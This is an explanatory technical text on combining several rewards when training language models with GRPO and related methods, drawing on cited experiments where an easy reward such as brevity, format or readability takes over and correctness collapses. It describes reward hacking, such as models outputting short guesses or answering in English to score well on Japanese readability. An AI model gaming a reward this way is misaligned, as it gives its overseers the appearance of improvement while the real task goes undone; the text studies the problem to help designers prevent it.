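Liu and colleagues recorded curves much like the ones in the example when they trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics problems. They trained it for 500 steps with 16 responses to each problem, using the same two rewards as for their 7-billion-parameter model, one point each for correctness and brevity. The length reward reached its maximum within roughly the first 100 steps. Correctness dropped over the same period and then recovered, under both plain GRPO and GDPO, though it recovered better under GDPO.

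The early drop is more surprising than it looks. A correct response earns at least one point and a wrong one at most one, so the correct responses to a given problem never have a lower average total than the wrong ones. If training only reweighted the responses to each problem according to their advantages, the share of correct ones could not fall. (The same is true under GDPO.)

This probably happens because a model uses the same parameters for every problem, so it can't adjust its responses to one without affecting the others. When a problem is too hard for the model, all 16 responses may be wrong. Their scores then differ only because of length, so training on that problem teaches the model only to be brief. The model then becomes briefer on other problems too, including those it can solve only with long reasoning. In the Price equation, this loss is closer to the transmission term than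 to the selection term.

Liu and colleagues' run on the larger model, which gave length credit only to correct responses, fits this explanation. When every response to a problem is wrong, all of them score zero, so the rule removes the pressure towards brevity on that problem. Correctness dipped only slightly in this run and then gradually recovered.

How far the small model recovered depends on the test:

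| Test | Before training | After GRPO | After GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| MATH | 84.3% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Olympiad Bench | 44.1% | 44.3% | 46.6% |
| AMC | 62.0% | 64.5% | 69.0% |

After GRPO, the model was well above its starting accuracy on AMC and well below it on AIME. Before training, 91.5% of its AIME responses exceeded the length limit, the highest share on any of the tests, so it makes sense that shortening responses reduced accuracy the most there. An average over all four tests would hide this difference.

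After about 400 steps of GRPO, correctness began to fall again. The average length reward stayed nearly perfect, but the longest response in each batch grew sharply. Brevity wasn't improving, so this second fall wasn't a trade between the two rewards. By the gradient rule, if the total keeps falling, the steps no longer follow its gradient closely. Liu and colleagues call the second fall a partial training collapse and link it to inaccurate advantages under GRPO, so changing the weights is unlikely to help when both curves get worse together.

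*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives a test for when one component's decline counts as interference from another. The component must have dropped from its peak by more than 15% of the range it covered during the run, and by more than its typical step-to-step noise. At least one other component must also have improved after that peak. A component that only levels off doesn't count. In the small example above, the decline in $A$ counts as interference if the run stops at time 3, but not if it continues to time 15, because $A$ then ends at its highest value.

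In the same paper, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on several rewards for 315 steps, but the hard component, accuracy on mathematics problems, peaked between steps 20 and 40. An 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B-Base, improved on all its objectives together, and its accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on one set of problems and from 0.49 to 0.95 on another. Whether two components compete therefore depends on the model as well as the rewards. A more capable model may have more ways to improve one component without reducing the other, like the one $y$ provides in the example.

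### Finding out why a component has stalled

A component can stay flat while the total rises because other components cancel its gains, because the model never produces a success for training to reinforce, or because the component has reached a ceiling. All three causes produce the same curve, but they need different fixes.

In the two-parameter example at the start, the first component's own term and the cross term cancel when $w_1$ is exactly 2/3, while the second component rises at 1.33. The scores themselves can also offset each other. Liu and colleagues describe a group of three responses in which two succeed only on one reward and the third succeeds only on the other. Every response has a total of 1, so every advantage under GRPO is zero, although both components vary within the group.

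A component can stall because the model rarely samples a success. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 responses has about a 15% chance of containing a correct one. At 0.1%, the chance is below 2%. In a group with no correct response, every response scores zero for correctness, so correctness contributes nothing to the advantages, while an easier component can still change the model.

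In Liu and colleagues' experiments on tool use, models had to call outside programs in a fixed format. Before training, one model followed the format in only 4.7% of its test responses. The researchers sampled four responses to each question, so if the rate was similar in training, about 82% of these groups of four had no well-formatted response. Plain GRPO still raised the rate of correct formatting to 76%. A variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation improved the model's tool calls but never raised the format reward, and the finished model followed the format 0% of the time. So rare successes make a stall more likely, but the training method also matters.

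A component can stall because the model cannot solve the remaining problems. It can also stall because the score does not reward further improvement, as when a length reward gives the same point to a response of 3,900 tokens and one of 400. Errors in the reference answers can keep measured accuracy below 100%, however good the model is.

A component's average doesn't distinguish these causes. Suppose a model is correct in half of its responses. It might solve every problem half the time, so many groups contain both correct and wrong responses, and correctness can influence training. Or it might always solve half of the problems and never solve the others, so no group contains both, and correctness has no influence on training. The standard deviation across the whole batch is 0.5 in both cases.

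For a component that is either 0 or 1, it is better to record the share of groups in which every response fails, the share in which every response succeeds, and the share with mixed results. For a score with more levels, the average spread within a group gives similar information. A short training run on the stalled component alone, starting from the current model, is a further check.

| Cause of the stall | What the groups look like | What happens when the component trains alone |
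|---|---|---|
| Other components cancel its gains | Many are mixed | It starts to rise |
| The model produces no successes | Nearly all fail throughout | It stays flat, at least until a success turns up |
| It has reached a ceiling | Nearly all succeed throughout, or the same problems keep failing | It stays flat |

If many groups are mixed, the covariance between the component and the total within each group shows whether the total is rewarding the component, and it can be calculated from scores the training program already has. A covariance near zero points to cancelling in the scores. If the covariance is clearly positive and the component still doesn't rise, the cancelling is probably happening in the shared parameters, as it seems to have done in the mathematics runs. To confirm this, the designer can calculate a separate gradient for each component and measure the angles between them,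 as *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference* does throughout training. This takes more computation, because each component needs its own backward pass through the model.

The right fix depends on why the component stalled. If other components are cancelling its gains, giving it more weight helps, and in the two-parameter example any weight above 2/3 is enough. More weight does nothing in a group where every response fails, because the scores are all zero and stay zero at any weight. In that case the designer needs easier problems, larger groups or partial credit. If the component has reached a ceiling, the designer has to decide whether the model has done all it can or whether the score has stopped measuring further improvement. If the total and every component have gone flat, the model may have reached the Pareto front, where a larger weight will raise the stalled component only by lowering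 another.

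## When the easier component takes over for good

Correctness can recover from a dip only while the model still gives some correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so when a behaviour becomes rare, so do the examples that could reinforce it. If short wrong answers replace the correct ones, the run can end in a takeover, with brevity near its maximum and correctness collapsed.

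### How sampling locks in an early lead

In one example, each of eight responses in a GRPO group can earn one point for correctness and one for brevity. Seven are short and wrong, so each scores 1. The table shows what happens to the eighth.

| Eighth response | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | +2.65 |
| Correct but long | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | −2.65 |

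A long correct response gets no reinforcement in this group because it ties with the short wrong ones. Only a response that is both correct and short can move the model back towards correct answers. If the model no longer writes such responses, every group consists of ties and wrong answers, and the scores don't favour correctness.

Correctness can still recover as long as some short correct responses remain. When every response in a group is short, the length reward adds the same amount to every total, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves that once an auxiliary reward is constant, the advantages are identical to those from training on correctness alone. This is probably why correctness recovered in Liu and colleagues' runs after the length reward reached its maximum.

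The speed of a recovery depends heavily on how much is left to build on. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked this out for a small learner with two tasks that share a parameter. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be its chances of success at the two tasks, and write $v_1$ for $J_1(1-J_1)$ and $v_2$ for $J_2(1-J_2)$. Then

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = v_1\,(2v_1 - v_2)$$

The $v_2$ in the brackets is interference from the second task. At $J_1 = 0.05$ and $J_2 = 0.3$, it is larger than $2v_1$, so $J_1$ falls while $J_2$ rises. Once the learner has mastered the second task, the interference disappears and $J_1$ can rise again. But $J_1$ rises about 80 times more slowly at a success rate of 1% than at 10%.

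These long plateaus disappeared when Schaul and colleagues gave the same learner the right answers instead of letting it learn from its own attempts. Their two components are separate tasks, so the result is only an analogy for a reward that adds a brevity score to a correctness score for the same response.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) studies a learner that chooses among three actions and follows the exact gradient. In theory, it always reaches the best action eventually, wherever it starts. One run began with a 5% chance of choosing the best action and a 1% chance of choosing the second best, and had nearly converged on the best action after 100 steps. With those two percentages swapped, the learner first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

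Mei and Osband (2026) describe a problem they call self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. When training makes a poor action less likely, most of the freed probability goes to whichever action is already common, and the best action can become less likely at first. The problem is worse in real training, which samples only a handful of responses to each prompt, so a correct response with a one-in-a-million chance will in practice never appear.

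### When the easier behaviour has the higher total

Sometimes there is nothing to escape to, because the takeover is the outcome with the highest composite score. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse a small model of this case. It has two rewards that are each 0 or 1: a primary reward $R_P$, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward $R_A$, such as brevity. For a given prompt, the language model chooses among three kinds of response:

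- A useless response earns neither reward.
- An easy response always earns $R_A$, and also earns $R_P$ with probability $\eta$.
- A hard response earns both rewards with probability $\eta$. Failing that, it earns $R_P$ alone with probability $\rho$ and otherwise nothing.

Li and colleagues call $\eta$ the compatibility of the rewards and $\rho$ the primary success rate. In their main example, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, and the true objective is $0.9R_P + 0.1R_A$.

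| | Easy response | Hard response |
|---|---|---|
| Earns both rewards | 10% | 10% |
| Earns only the auxiliary reward | 90% | 0% |
| Earns only the primary reward | 0% | 81% |
| Earns nothing | 0% | 9% |
| Average of $R_P + R_A$ | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Average true objective | 0.19 | 0.83 |

The easy response scores higher on the plain sum because it always gets at least one point, while the hard response gets nothing 9% of the time. The hard response is more than four times as good by the true objective.

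Li and colleagues prove that GRPO ends up with the easy response from any starting point if $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1. The theorem covers every symmetric rule, meaning one that gives the same total when the two scores are swapped, as long as one success gives a higher total than none and a second success never lowers the total. It applies to averaged training, in which the expected update replaces each random one.

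The proof compares the two responses using shared random draws. If the easy response earns both rewards, so does the hard one. Otherwise the easy response earns one point for certain, while the hard one earns a point only with probability $\rho$. The easy response's total is therefore never lower than the hard one's and is sometimes higher. Since a higher reward never lowers a response's advantage within its group, the easy response also has the higher average advantage at every stage of training. Advantages average zero, so the useless response disappears, and the easy one eventually replaces the hard one.

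The easier component can take a long time to take over, and the optimisation can look successful for much of that time. Li and colleagues started one calculation with 45% hard responses and 5% easy ones. The share of hard responses and the true objective both rose at first. The easy response then took over, reaching 99% after 10,235 steps.

The easy response has the higher expected total, so even an ideal optimiser would choose it. The proof adds that neither GRPO's normalisation nor a large head start for the hard response prevents the easy one from taking over. The model holds $\rho$ fixed, whereas a real language model can get better at the hard task as it trains.

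The starting point does matter when the two responses have equal expected totals. With $\rho = 1$ and $\eta = 0$, each response always earns one point. Li and colleagues simulated 300 GRPO runs that began with 42% easy responses and 28% hard ones, and the easy response won every time. When the two responses began equally common, the easy one won about half of 1,000 runs. Because the totals are equal, the whole effect comes from the more common response receiving more of the reinforcement.

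Unequal weights can reverse the choice. With weights $w_P$ and $w_A$, the hard response's expected total exceeds the easy one's by

$$(1-\eta)(\rho\, w_P - w_A)$$

so an optimiser that follows the exact expected reward chooses the hard response whenever $w_A/w_P$ is below $\rho$. In the example, a ratio of 0.8 is low enough: with $w_P = 1$, the hard response averages 0.99 and the easy one 0.90. In this model, then, the fault is equal weights where the true objective has unequal ones. But each prompt has its own $\rho$. A ratio of 0.8 protects a problem that the model solves 90% of the time and not one that it solves 30% of the time. GRPO can be less forgiving still, because its normalisation can cancel a small weight.

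### Takeovers in trained language models

Li and colleagues tested these predictions on two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained both models on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps, with at most 512 tokens per response. A correct answer earned the primary reward. In one setting, any response under 200 tokens earned the auxiliary reward. In another, any negative final answer earned it. Only about 5% of the problems have negative answers, so this second auxiliary reward imitates a faulty grader.

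They also trained the models to write programs. The primary reward required a program to pass every test, and the auxiliary reward required it to run in under 60 milliseconds. A stricter version lowered the limit to 3 milliseconds, and no correct program ran that fast.

The table gives pass@4, the chance that at least one of four responses is correct, on problems held out from training.

| Auxiliary reward | Model | Untrained | Correctness alone | Plain sum |
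|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | 1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.138 |
| Under 200 tokens | 4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 |
| Negative answer | 1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 |
| Negative answer | 4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 |
| Under 60 ms | 1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.096 |
| Under 60 ms | 4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 |
| Under 3 ms | 1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.000 |
| Under 3 ms | 4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 |

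With the brevity reward, both models stopped reasoning and wrote only a guess, averaging nine tokens. When asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, the smaller model answered 1. The version that Li and colleagues had trained on correctness alone worked through the problem in 205 tokens and got the correct answer, 4.

The larger model's guesses still scored higher than the untrained model's responses, 0.220 to 0.076. The untrained model's responses averaged 497 tokens, so many of them were probably cut off before reaching an answer. A developer who compared the trained model only with its starting point would see an improvement and miss the loss relative to training on correctness alone.

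The 60-millisecond reward had a more mixed effect on the larger model. Average running time fell from 486 milliseconds with the correctness reward alone to 63 with the summed reward. The share of programs that were both correct and faster than a human reference solution rose from 16.4% to 20.1%. The model solved far fewer problems, but someone with no use for slow programs might accept that trade.

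Li and colleagues' figures for single responses suggest that the sum was at fault in the brevity runs, and that training did not get stuck. The larger model trained on the plain sum was brief in all of its held-out responses and correct in 20.7%, for a total of 1.21. The one trained on correctness alone was brief in 19.9% and correct in 50.3%, for a total of 0.70, so the collapsed model did much better on the score it was trained to maximise.

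With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, the order reverses, and the model trained on correctness alone would score 0.47 while the collapsed one would score 0.29. But when Li and colleagues trained the larger model on those weights, it still collapsed and finished at 0.28. The new weights had corrected the objective, but the model finished far below a score it could have reached.

Another run suggests that the collapse persists even after the auxiliary reward is removed. Li and colleagues tried a method that automatically lowers the auxiliary weight while more than half of the responses earn the auxiliary reward. The weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training then rewarded only correctness. The larger model still finished with nine-token guesses and a pass@4 of 0.222.

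The collapsed models also gave training little variety to learn from. Under the plain sum, 20.7% of the larger model's single responses were correct, and it solved only 22.0% of problems when given four attempts, so at most about 5% of problems can have had both right and wrong answers among their four responses. When the model was trained on correctness alone, that share was at least 17%. GRPO learns about correctness only from groups that mix right and wrong responses, so this fits the lock-in explanation, though the figures come from held-out problems rather than the training groups.

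A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't help either. At a coefficient of 0.01 the models collapsed anyway, and at 1 they barely learned anything.

Li and colleagues devised all their auxiliary rewards for the experiment. Developers do reward short answers and fast programs, so those two settings have some practical relevance. The negative-answer and 3-millisecond rewards are deliberate traps, and they also produced the deepest collapses. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, provides some evidence from a less artificial case. It describes a search agent with extra rewards for grounding its answers in sources, keeping costs down and avoiding redundancy. When the rewards were simply summed, the agent earned these extra ones even for wrong answers. The developers fixed this by making them conditional on correctness.

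### A collapse within five steps

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. The length reward gave full marks up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at the 3,000-token maximum. Format and length took over between steps 35 and 40, when the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2.

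According to Yuan and colleagues, the problem begins because very different responses can have the same total score. Format and length are easier to learn than mathematics, so responses that satisfy both but get the answer wrong quickly become common. In the next stage, which they call shortcut lock-in, these responses fill the groups, leaving few correct ones to compare them with, and the training signal for accuracy weakens.

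It could fade quickly. Yuan and colleagues sampled a group of eight responses to each problem. As a rough estimate, if every problem were equally hard, the share of groups with at least one correct response would have fallen from 91% to 53% in those five steps. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true shares were probably lower.

A short wrong answer in the right format scores 2 here, and a correct one that satisfies every component scores 3. Unlike in Li and colleagues' model, a response that beats the shortcut on the sum exists, but it is unclear whether training could have reached it.

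Training Qwen3-4B with static equal weights lowered its average accuracy on three test sets from 55.9% to 37.5%. A method that keeps changing the weights reached 51.2%, and its average format and length scores were also slightly higher than the static run's. The static run therefore did not reach a model that was better on all three averages.

This is good evidence that the static run got stuck, but weaker evidence that it was permanently stuck. The finished model still solved 72% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test, compared with 86.4% before training. The main results also come from single runs.

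The same pattern appeared in a task where models answered questions from retrieved passages, with rewards for correctness and citations. On one set of questions, the static sum raised Llama-3.1-8B's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7, while correctness fell from 21.7 to 14.8. In one case, the passages named the person the question asked about, Rob Davies. The model cited the right passage and wrote fluently about the Department of Trade and Industry, but never gave his name.

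### Runs where the same sum did no harm

Yuan and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-Math-7B, an older model without instruction training, on the same static sum of accuracy, format and length. Its average accuracy rose from 8.5% to 15.9%.

| Average score | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | DeepSeek-Math-7B before | DeepSeek-Math-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.9 | 37.5 | 8.5 | 15.9 |
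| Format | 25.6 | 94.4 | 19.9 | 97.8 |
| Length | 56.4 | 94.2 | 68.5 | 97.8 |

One plausible reason is that the older model had little accuracy to lose and could improve a lot by finishing its answers in a readable form. Despite the gain, the sum may still have done harm. Yuan and colleagues report no run on accuracy alone, which might have raised the score further, and their adaptive weights reached 18.6%. On AIME, the hardest of the three tests, the static sum reduced accuracy from 0.6% to zero.

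The easier component has little opportunity to take over when all the components rise together. In a third task, Yuan and colleagues rewarded open-ended answers for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, using a reward model's scores. These scores were highly correlated, and training on the static sum raised all three in both models.

The training algorithm also matters. With the same static sum, Qwen3-4B ended at 54.3% accuracy on the mathematics tests under PPO, an older method that GRPO simplifies, and at 52.5% under GDPO. Both scores are slightly below the untrained model's and far above the 37.5% under GRPO.

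In Li and colleagues' experiments, the 0.9/0.1 weighting worked in one setting. The 4-billion-parameter model with the negative-answer reward finished with a pass@4 of 0.616, close to the 0.634 from correctness alone, and only 4.1% of its answers were negative. The same weights failed on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where 99.9% of answers became negative. They also tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model. Lower weights delayed the takeover, but the auxiliary reward eventually took over in every run.

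### What makes recovery more likely

No experiment has varied all the likely causes separately, so any account of why some runs recover and others collapse is partly inference. One likely cause is the tightness of the auxiliary target, because a tight target can leave training with few correct, short responses to reinforce. Liu and colleagues set a limit of 4,000 tokens. Before training, their smaller model solved 84.3% of the problems in the MATH test and exceeded the limit on 35.0%, so at least 49% of its responses were both correct and within the limit. In Li and colleagues' setting, with a 200-token target and harder problems, only 0.3% of the 4-billion-parameter model's responses were both correct and short before training.

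Results from Llama models support this reading. Li and colleagues gave the models easier problems, about half of which they could already solve, and a 128-token target. Under the plain sum, the 8-billion-parameter model learned to reason within 128 tokens and kept its accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62, compared with 0.77 when only correctness was rewarded. The 3-billion-parameter model collapsed to guesses of six to eight tokens. With the negative-answer reward, where almost no response can earn both points, both models collapsed.

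How tight a length limit is depends on how long a response the problem needs. Yuan and colleagues' limit of 2,800 tokens was much tighter on AIME, where the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 26 out of 100 for length, than on MATH-500, where it scored 87. On a hard problem, a long attempt that reaches the maximum length may earn nothing, while a quick wrong answer in the right format earns two points out of three. Difficulty therefore makes correct responses rarer and also makes more of them exceed the limit.

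Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that the takeover also depends on whether the length term applies to wrong answers as well as correct ones. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 1,200 steps, with a bonus for brevity in correct answers and a penalty on the length of wrong answers that varied between runs. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, where the untrained model scored 88.8%.

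| Penalty weight on wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6% | 84.4% |
| 0, second run | 87.8% | 59.6% |
| 0.01 | 87.8% | 65.8% |
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 61.8% |
| 0.10 | 86.8% | 66.2% |

(As printed, their formula would reward wrong answers for being longer, but the text and the proof both describe a penalty on length. A separate run with an unambiguous length penalty on every answer also collapsed, to 68.0%.)

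Every run with a penalty on wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01. One of the two runs without the penalty also collapsed, and it differed from the surviving run only in its random seed. Removing the penalty seems to help, but the outcome still depends partly on chance, and two runs are too few to estimate how much.

Lee and colleagues also argue that all-or-nothing length rewards are safe because a small change in length usually leaves the reward unchanged. Li and colleagues' 200-token reward is a counterexample. When a group contains responses on both sides of the threshold, the reward still separates the short ones from the long ones, which is enough to favour a short guess.

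The table also shows that a collapse can come late in training, since all five runs were within two points of one another at step 400. When Li and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with the negative-answer reward, it kept pace with correctness-only training for most of the run, but its accuracy then fell to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for correctness-only training. The 4-billion-parameter model that did not collapse under the 0.9/0.1 weighting was trained for 500 steps, and it might have collapsed in a longer run.

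A severe collapse can reverse. With a brevity target of 512 tokens, the same 30-billion-parameter model's median response shrank from 586 tokens to 9 early in training. The length then rebounded and fluctuated for the rest of the run, and the model finished with an accuracy of 0.579. A developer can't count on such a rebound, and the run whose auxiliary weight fell to zero suggests that removing the auxiliary pressure after a collapse may not be enough to reverse it. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse is safer.

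## Why the stated weights are not the weights that act

In one of Li and colleagues' brevity runs, weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity made reasoning the higher-scoring behaviour, but the model still collapsed into guessing. A component's effective weight, meaning its influence on what the optimiser does, depends on the units and spread of the scores and on how the training method normalises them. The ratio of effective weights during training can therefore be very different from the stated nine to one, and it can change from one prompt to the next.

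### Units and spread

Multiplying a score by ten has the same effect on the sum as multiplying its weight by ten. If a developer starts measuring a length penalty in tokens instead of thousands of tokens without changing the weight, length counts a thousand times as much. Scores with different ranges cause the same problem less visibly. When Liu and colleagues trained models to call tools, they scored correctness from −3 to 3 and format as 0 or 1. Both had a weight of 1, but going from the worst tool call to the best added 6 points, while fixing the format added 1.

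Scores with the same nominal range can differ in how much they vary. Suppose a designer gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and brevity a weight of 0.1, then picks the answer with the highest total. Every answer scores between 0.70 and 0.72 on helpfulness, while the brevity scores run from 0 to 1. Helpfulness can change the total by at most 0.018 and brevity by as much as 0.1, so brevity mostly decides which answer wins. If all the answers had the same helpfulness score, the weight on helpfulness would not affect the choice.

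When the components are uncorrelated, the correlation between one of them and the total is

$$\text{Corr}(s_i, F) = \frac{w_i \,\text{sd}(s_i)}{\text{sd}(F)}$$

so a reasonable measure of effective weight is the stated weight times the standard deviation. The standard deviation that matters is the one among responses that compete with each other, such as the group that GRPO samples for one prompt.

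A low effective weight is sometimes appropriate. If the candidates are about equally helpful, it makes sense to choose a short one. But a scoring model may give a good answer 0.72 and a terrible one 0.70, in which case a large difference in quality barely affects the sum.

### Why GRPO neglects rewards that vary little

GRPO's normalisation does not solve this, because it divides the whole total by one standard deviation, which leaves the components' proportions within the group unchanged. The component with the largest spread also largely determines that standard deviation. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards in which one accounts for 91% of the variance of the total. Its spread shrinks the other two rewards' contribution to the advantage.

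In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) derive the correlation between each reward and GRPO's advantage for large groups, and find that high-variance rewards dominate. They simulated two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, which by the formula above have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. Their method, also called MO-GRPO, divides each reward by its standard deviation within the group before adding, which makes both correlations 0.71.

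They tested this on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. In the training curves they show, the readability reward consistently varied more than the accuracy reward. Under GRPO, a Llama model learned to score well on readability by not writing Japanese. Asked to translate a sentence into easily readable Japanese, it produced a simple English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The MO-GRPO version was in Japanese and scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

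The last column of the table shows how often another language model, GPT-4o mini, preferred the output to the untrained model's.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
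| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |

The readability score was partly at fault, because it should not have rewarded English text. Ichihara and colleagues checked this on translation into Chinese, where GRPO raised Llama's share of non-Chinese outputs from 14.7% to 68.7%. Adding a large penalty for such outputs cut the share to 1.2%. With the penalty, the judge preferred GRPO's translations over those of the untrained model 71.5% of the time, up from 33.2%. MO-GRPO's translations were preferred 71.7% of the time without the penalty and 74.0% with it. In this case, either the penalty or MO-GRPO worked alone, and combining them added little.

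How the rewards are normalised seems to matter less than having a sensible scale. When Ichihara and colleagues measured each reward's mean and spread once, on older data, and kept those values fixed, the model didn't exploit the readability score either, though MO-GRPO did slightly better.

Giving competing rewards equal influence can leave both scores almost unchanged. On general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a quality score that tends to be higher for long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. GRPO raised a Qwen model's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO, which equalises the rewards' influence, ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to where it started. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter, but a designer who cared mainly about quality would disagree.

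### How a small weight can vanish

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cancel a stated weight completely. Suppose that none of the eight responses to a hard problem is correct and two are short. If brevity has weight $w$, the two short responses score $w$ and the other six score 0. The mean is $0.25w$ and the standard deviation is $0.433w$, so each short response has an advantage of

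$$\frac{w - 0.25w}{0.433w} = 1.73$$

The $w$ cancels. A designer who lowers the brevity weight from 1 to 0.01 hasn't changed the training signal on this problem.

The weight does matter if one of the other six responses is correct. The table gives the advantage of a short wrong response in each case, with a weight of 1 on correctness.

| Brevity weight | No response is correct | One long response is correct |
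|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| 0.1 | +1.73 | −0.15 |
| 0.01 | +1.73 | −0.36 |

A small weight therefore protects correctness on problems the model sometimes solves, but has no effect on problems the model never solves. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, about 43% of groups of eight responses contain no correct response. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups contain none.

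In practice, training programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so an extremely small weight does have less effect. With a constant of 0.0001, the brevity weight would have to be about 0.0001 to reduce the advantage to 0.5.

In their model of easy and hard responses, Li and colleagues calculated how far this narrows the choice of weights when no response can earn both rewards. The table shows how large the auxiliary weight can be, as a fraction of the primary weight, before training settles on the easy response.

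| Success rate of the hard response | Exact expected reward | GRPO, starting with 85% hard responses | GRPO, starting with 60% easy responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none |

GRPO tolerates larger auxiliary weights than the exact calculation does when the hard response usually succeeds. But when it succeeds 20% of the time or less, none of the tested ratios, down to 0.001, was safe from either starting point. Real training sets nearly always include problems that hard.

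This probably explains much of the collapse under the 0.9/0.1 weights. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model solved only 7.6% of the held-out problems in four attempts. If the training problems were similarly hard, the great majority of early groups would have contained no correct response, and any short response in them would have received the full advantage for brevity.

The same cancellation can be useful when a group's responses differ only in format, because GRPO scales that small difference in reward up to full size. This may be why the model in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling runs learned the format with GRPO but never learned it with the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

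### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues' GDPO, like MO-GRPO, normalises the rewards before adding them. For each response it

1. subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by that reward's standard deviation within the group;
2. multiplies the results by the stated weights and adds them;
3. normalises the sums again across the whole batch of prompts, so that the advantages don't grow as the designer adds rewards.

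Liu and colleagues' main example has two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. In one group, the first response gets neither reward and the second gets one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another, the second response gets both rewards, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups, because dividing by the standard deviation (calculated with $n-1$) removes the difference in size. Before the batch step, GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first group and ±1.41 in the second. Liu and colleagues argue that the second group should produce the stronger signal, since its better response satisfies both rewards.

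GDPO can also give different advantages to responses with equal totals. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves that summing first discards all information about how much each component contributed to a response's total. But a designer may not want that information. If the weights really express how much of one component is worth giving up for another, responses with equal totals are equally good and should get equal advantages.

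Separate normalisation partly fixes the vanishing weight. In a group with no correct response, the short ones now get $1.73w$ instead of 1.73. But the batch step then rescales everything, and the result depends on the other prompts. Suppose the brevity weight is 0.1, every group has two short responses out of eight, and brevity and correctness are uncorrelated. The advantage of a short response in an all-wrong group is then roughly:

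| Share of groups with both right and wrong answers | Advantage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.52 |
| 1% | 1.22 |
| 0% | 1.73 |

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), which builds on GDPO, derives the limiting case in which only one reward is active and it varies in $M$ of $B$ groups. The reward's weight then cancels, and the batch step multiplies the advantages by $\sqrt{B/M}$. So GDPO preserves the effect of a small weight only while the batch contains enough problems that the model solves only some of the time.

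For tool calling, Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps and averaged the results over five runs.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO was modestly better on both measures for both models. Hu and colleagues found a smaller difference when they used seven rewards to train four models to write programs. Average accuracy on four coding tests differed by at most 0.2 percentage points for the three smaller models, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead on the largest. Their own method, CorrGRPO, had the highest average at every size. It keeps the balance between the rewards and changes only the number that GRPO divides the total by. This suggests that how strongly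 each prompt counts can matter as much as the balance between the rewards within it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends GDPO for rewards with very different scales and gives the setting that enables it in Hugging Face's trainer. It also says that GDPO makes each reward contribute in proportion to its weight, but this is true only under conditions that real rewards often don't meet.

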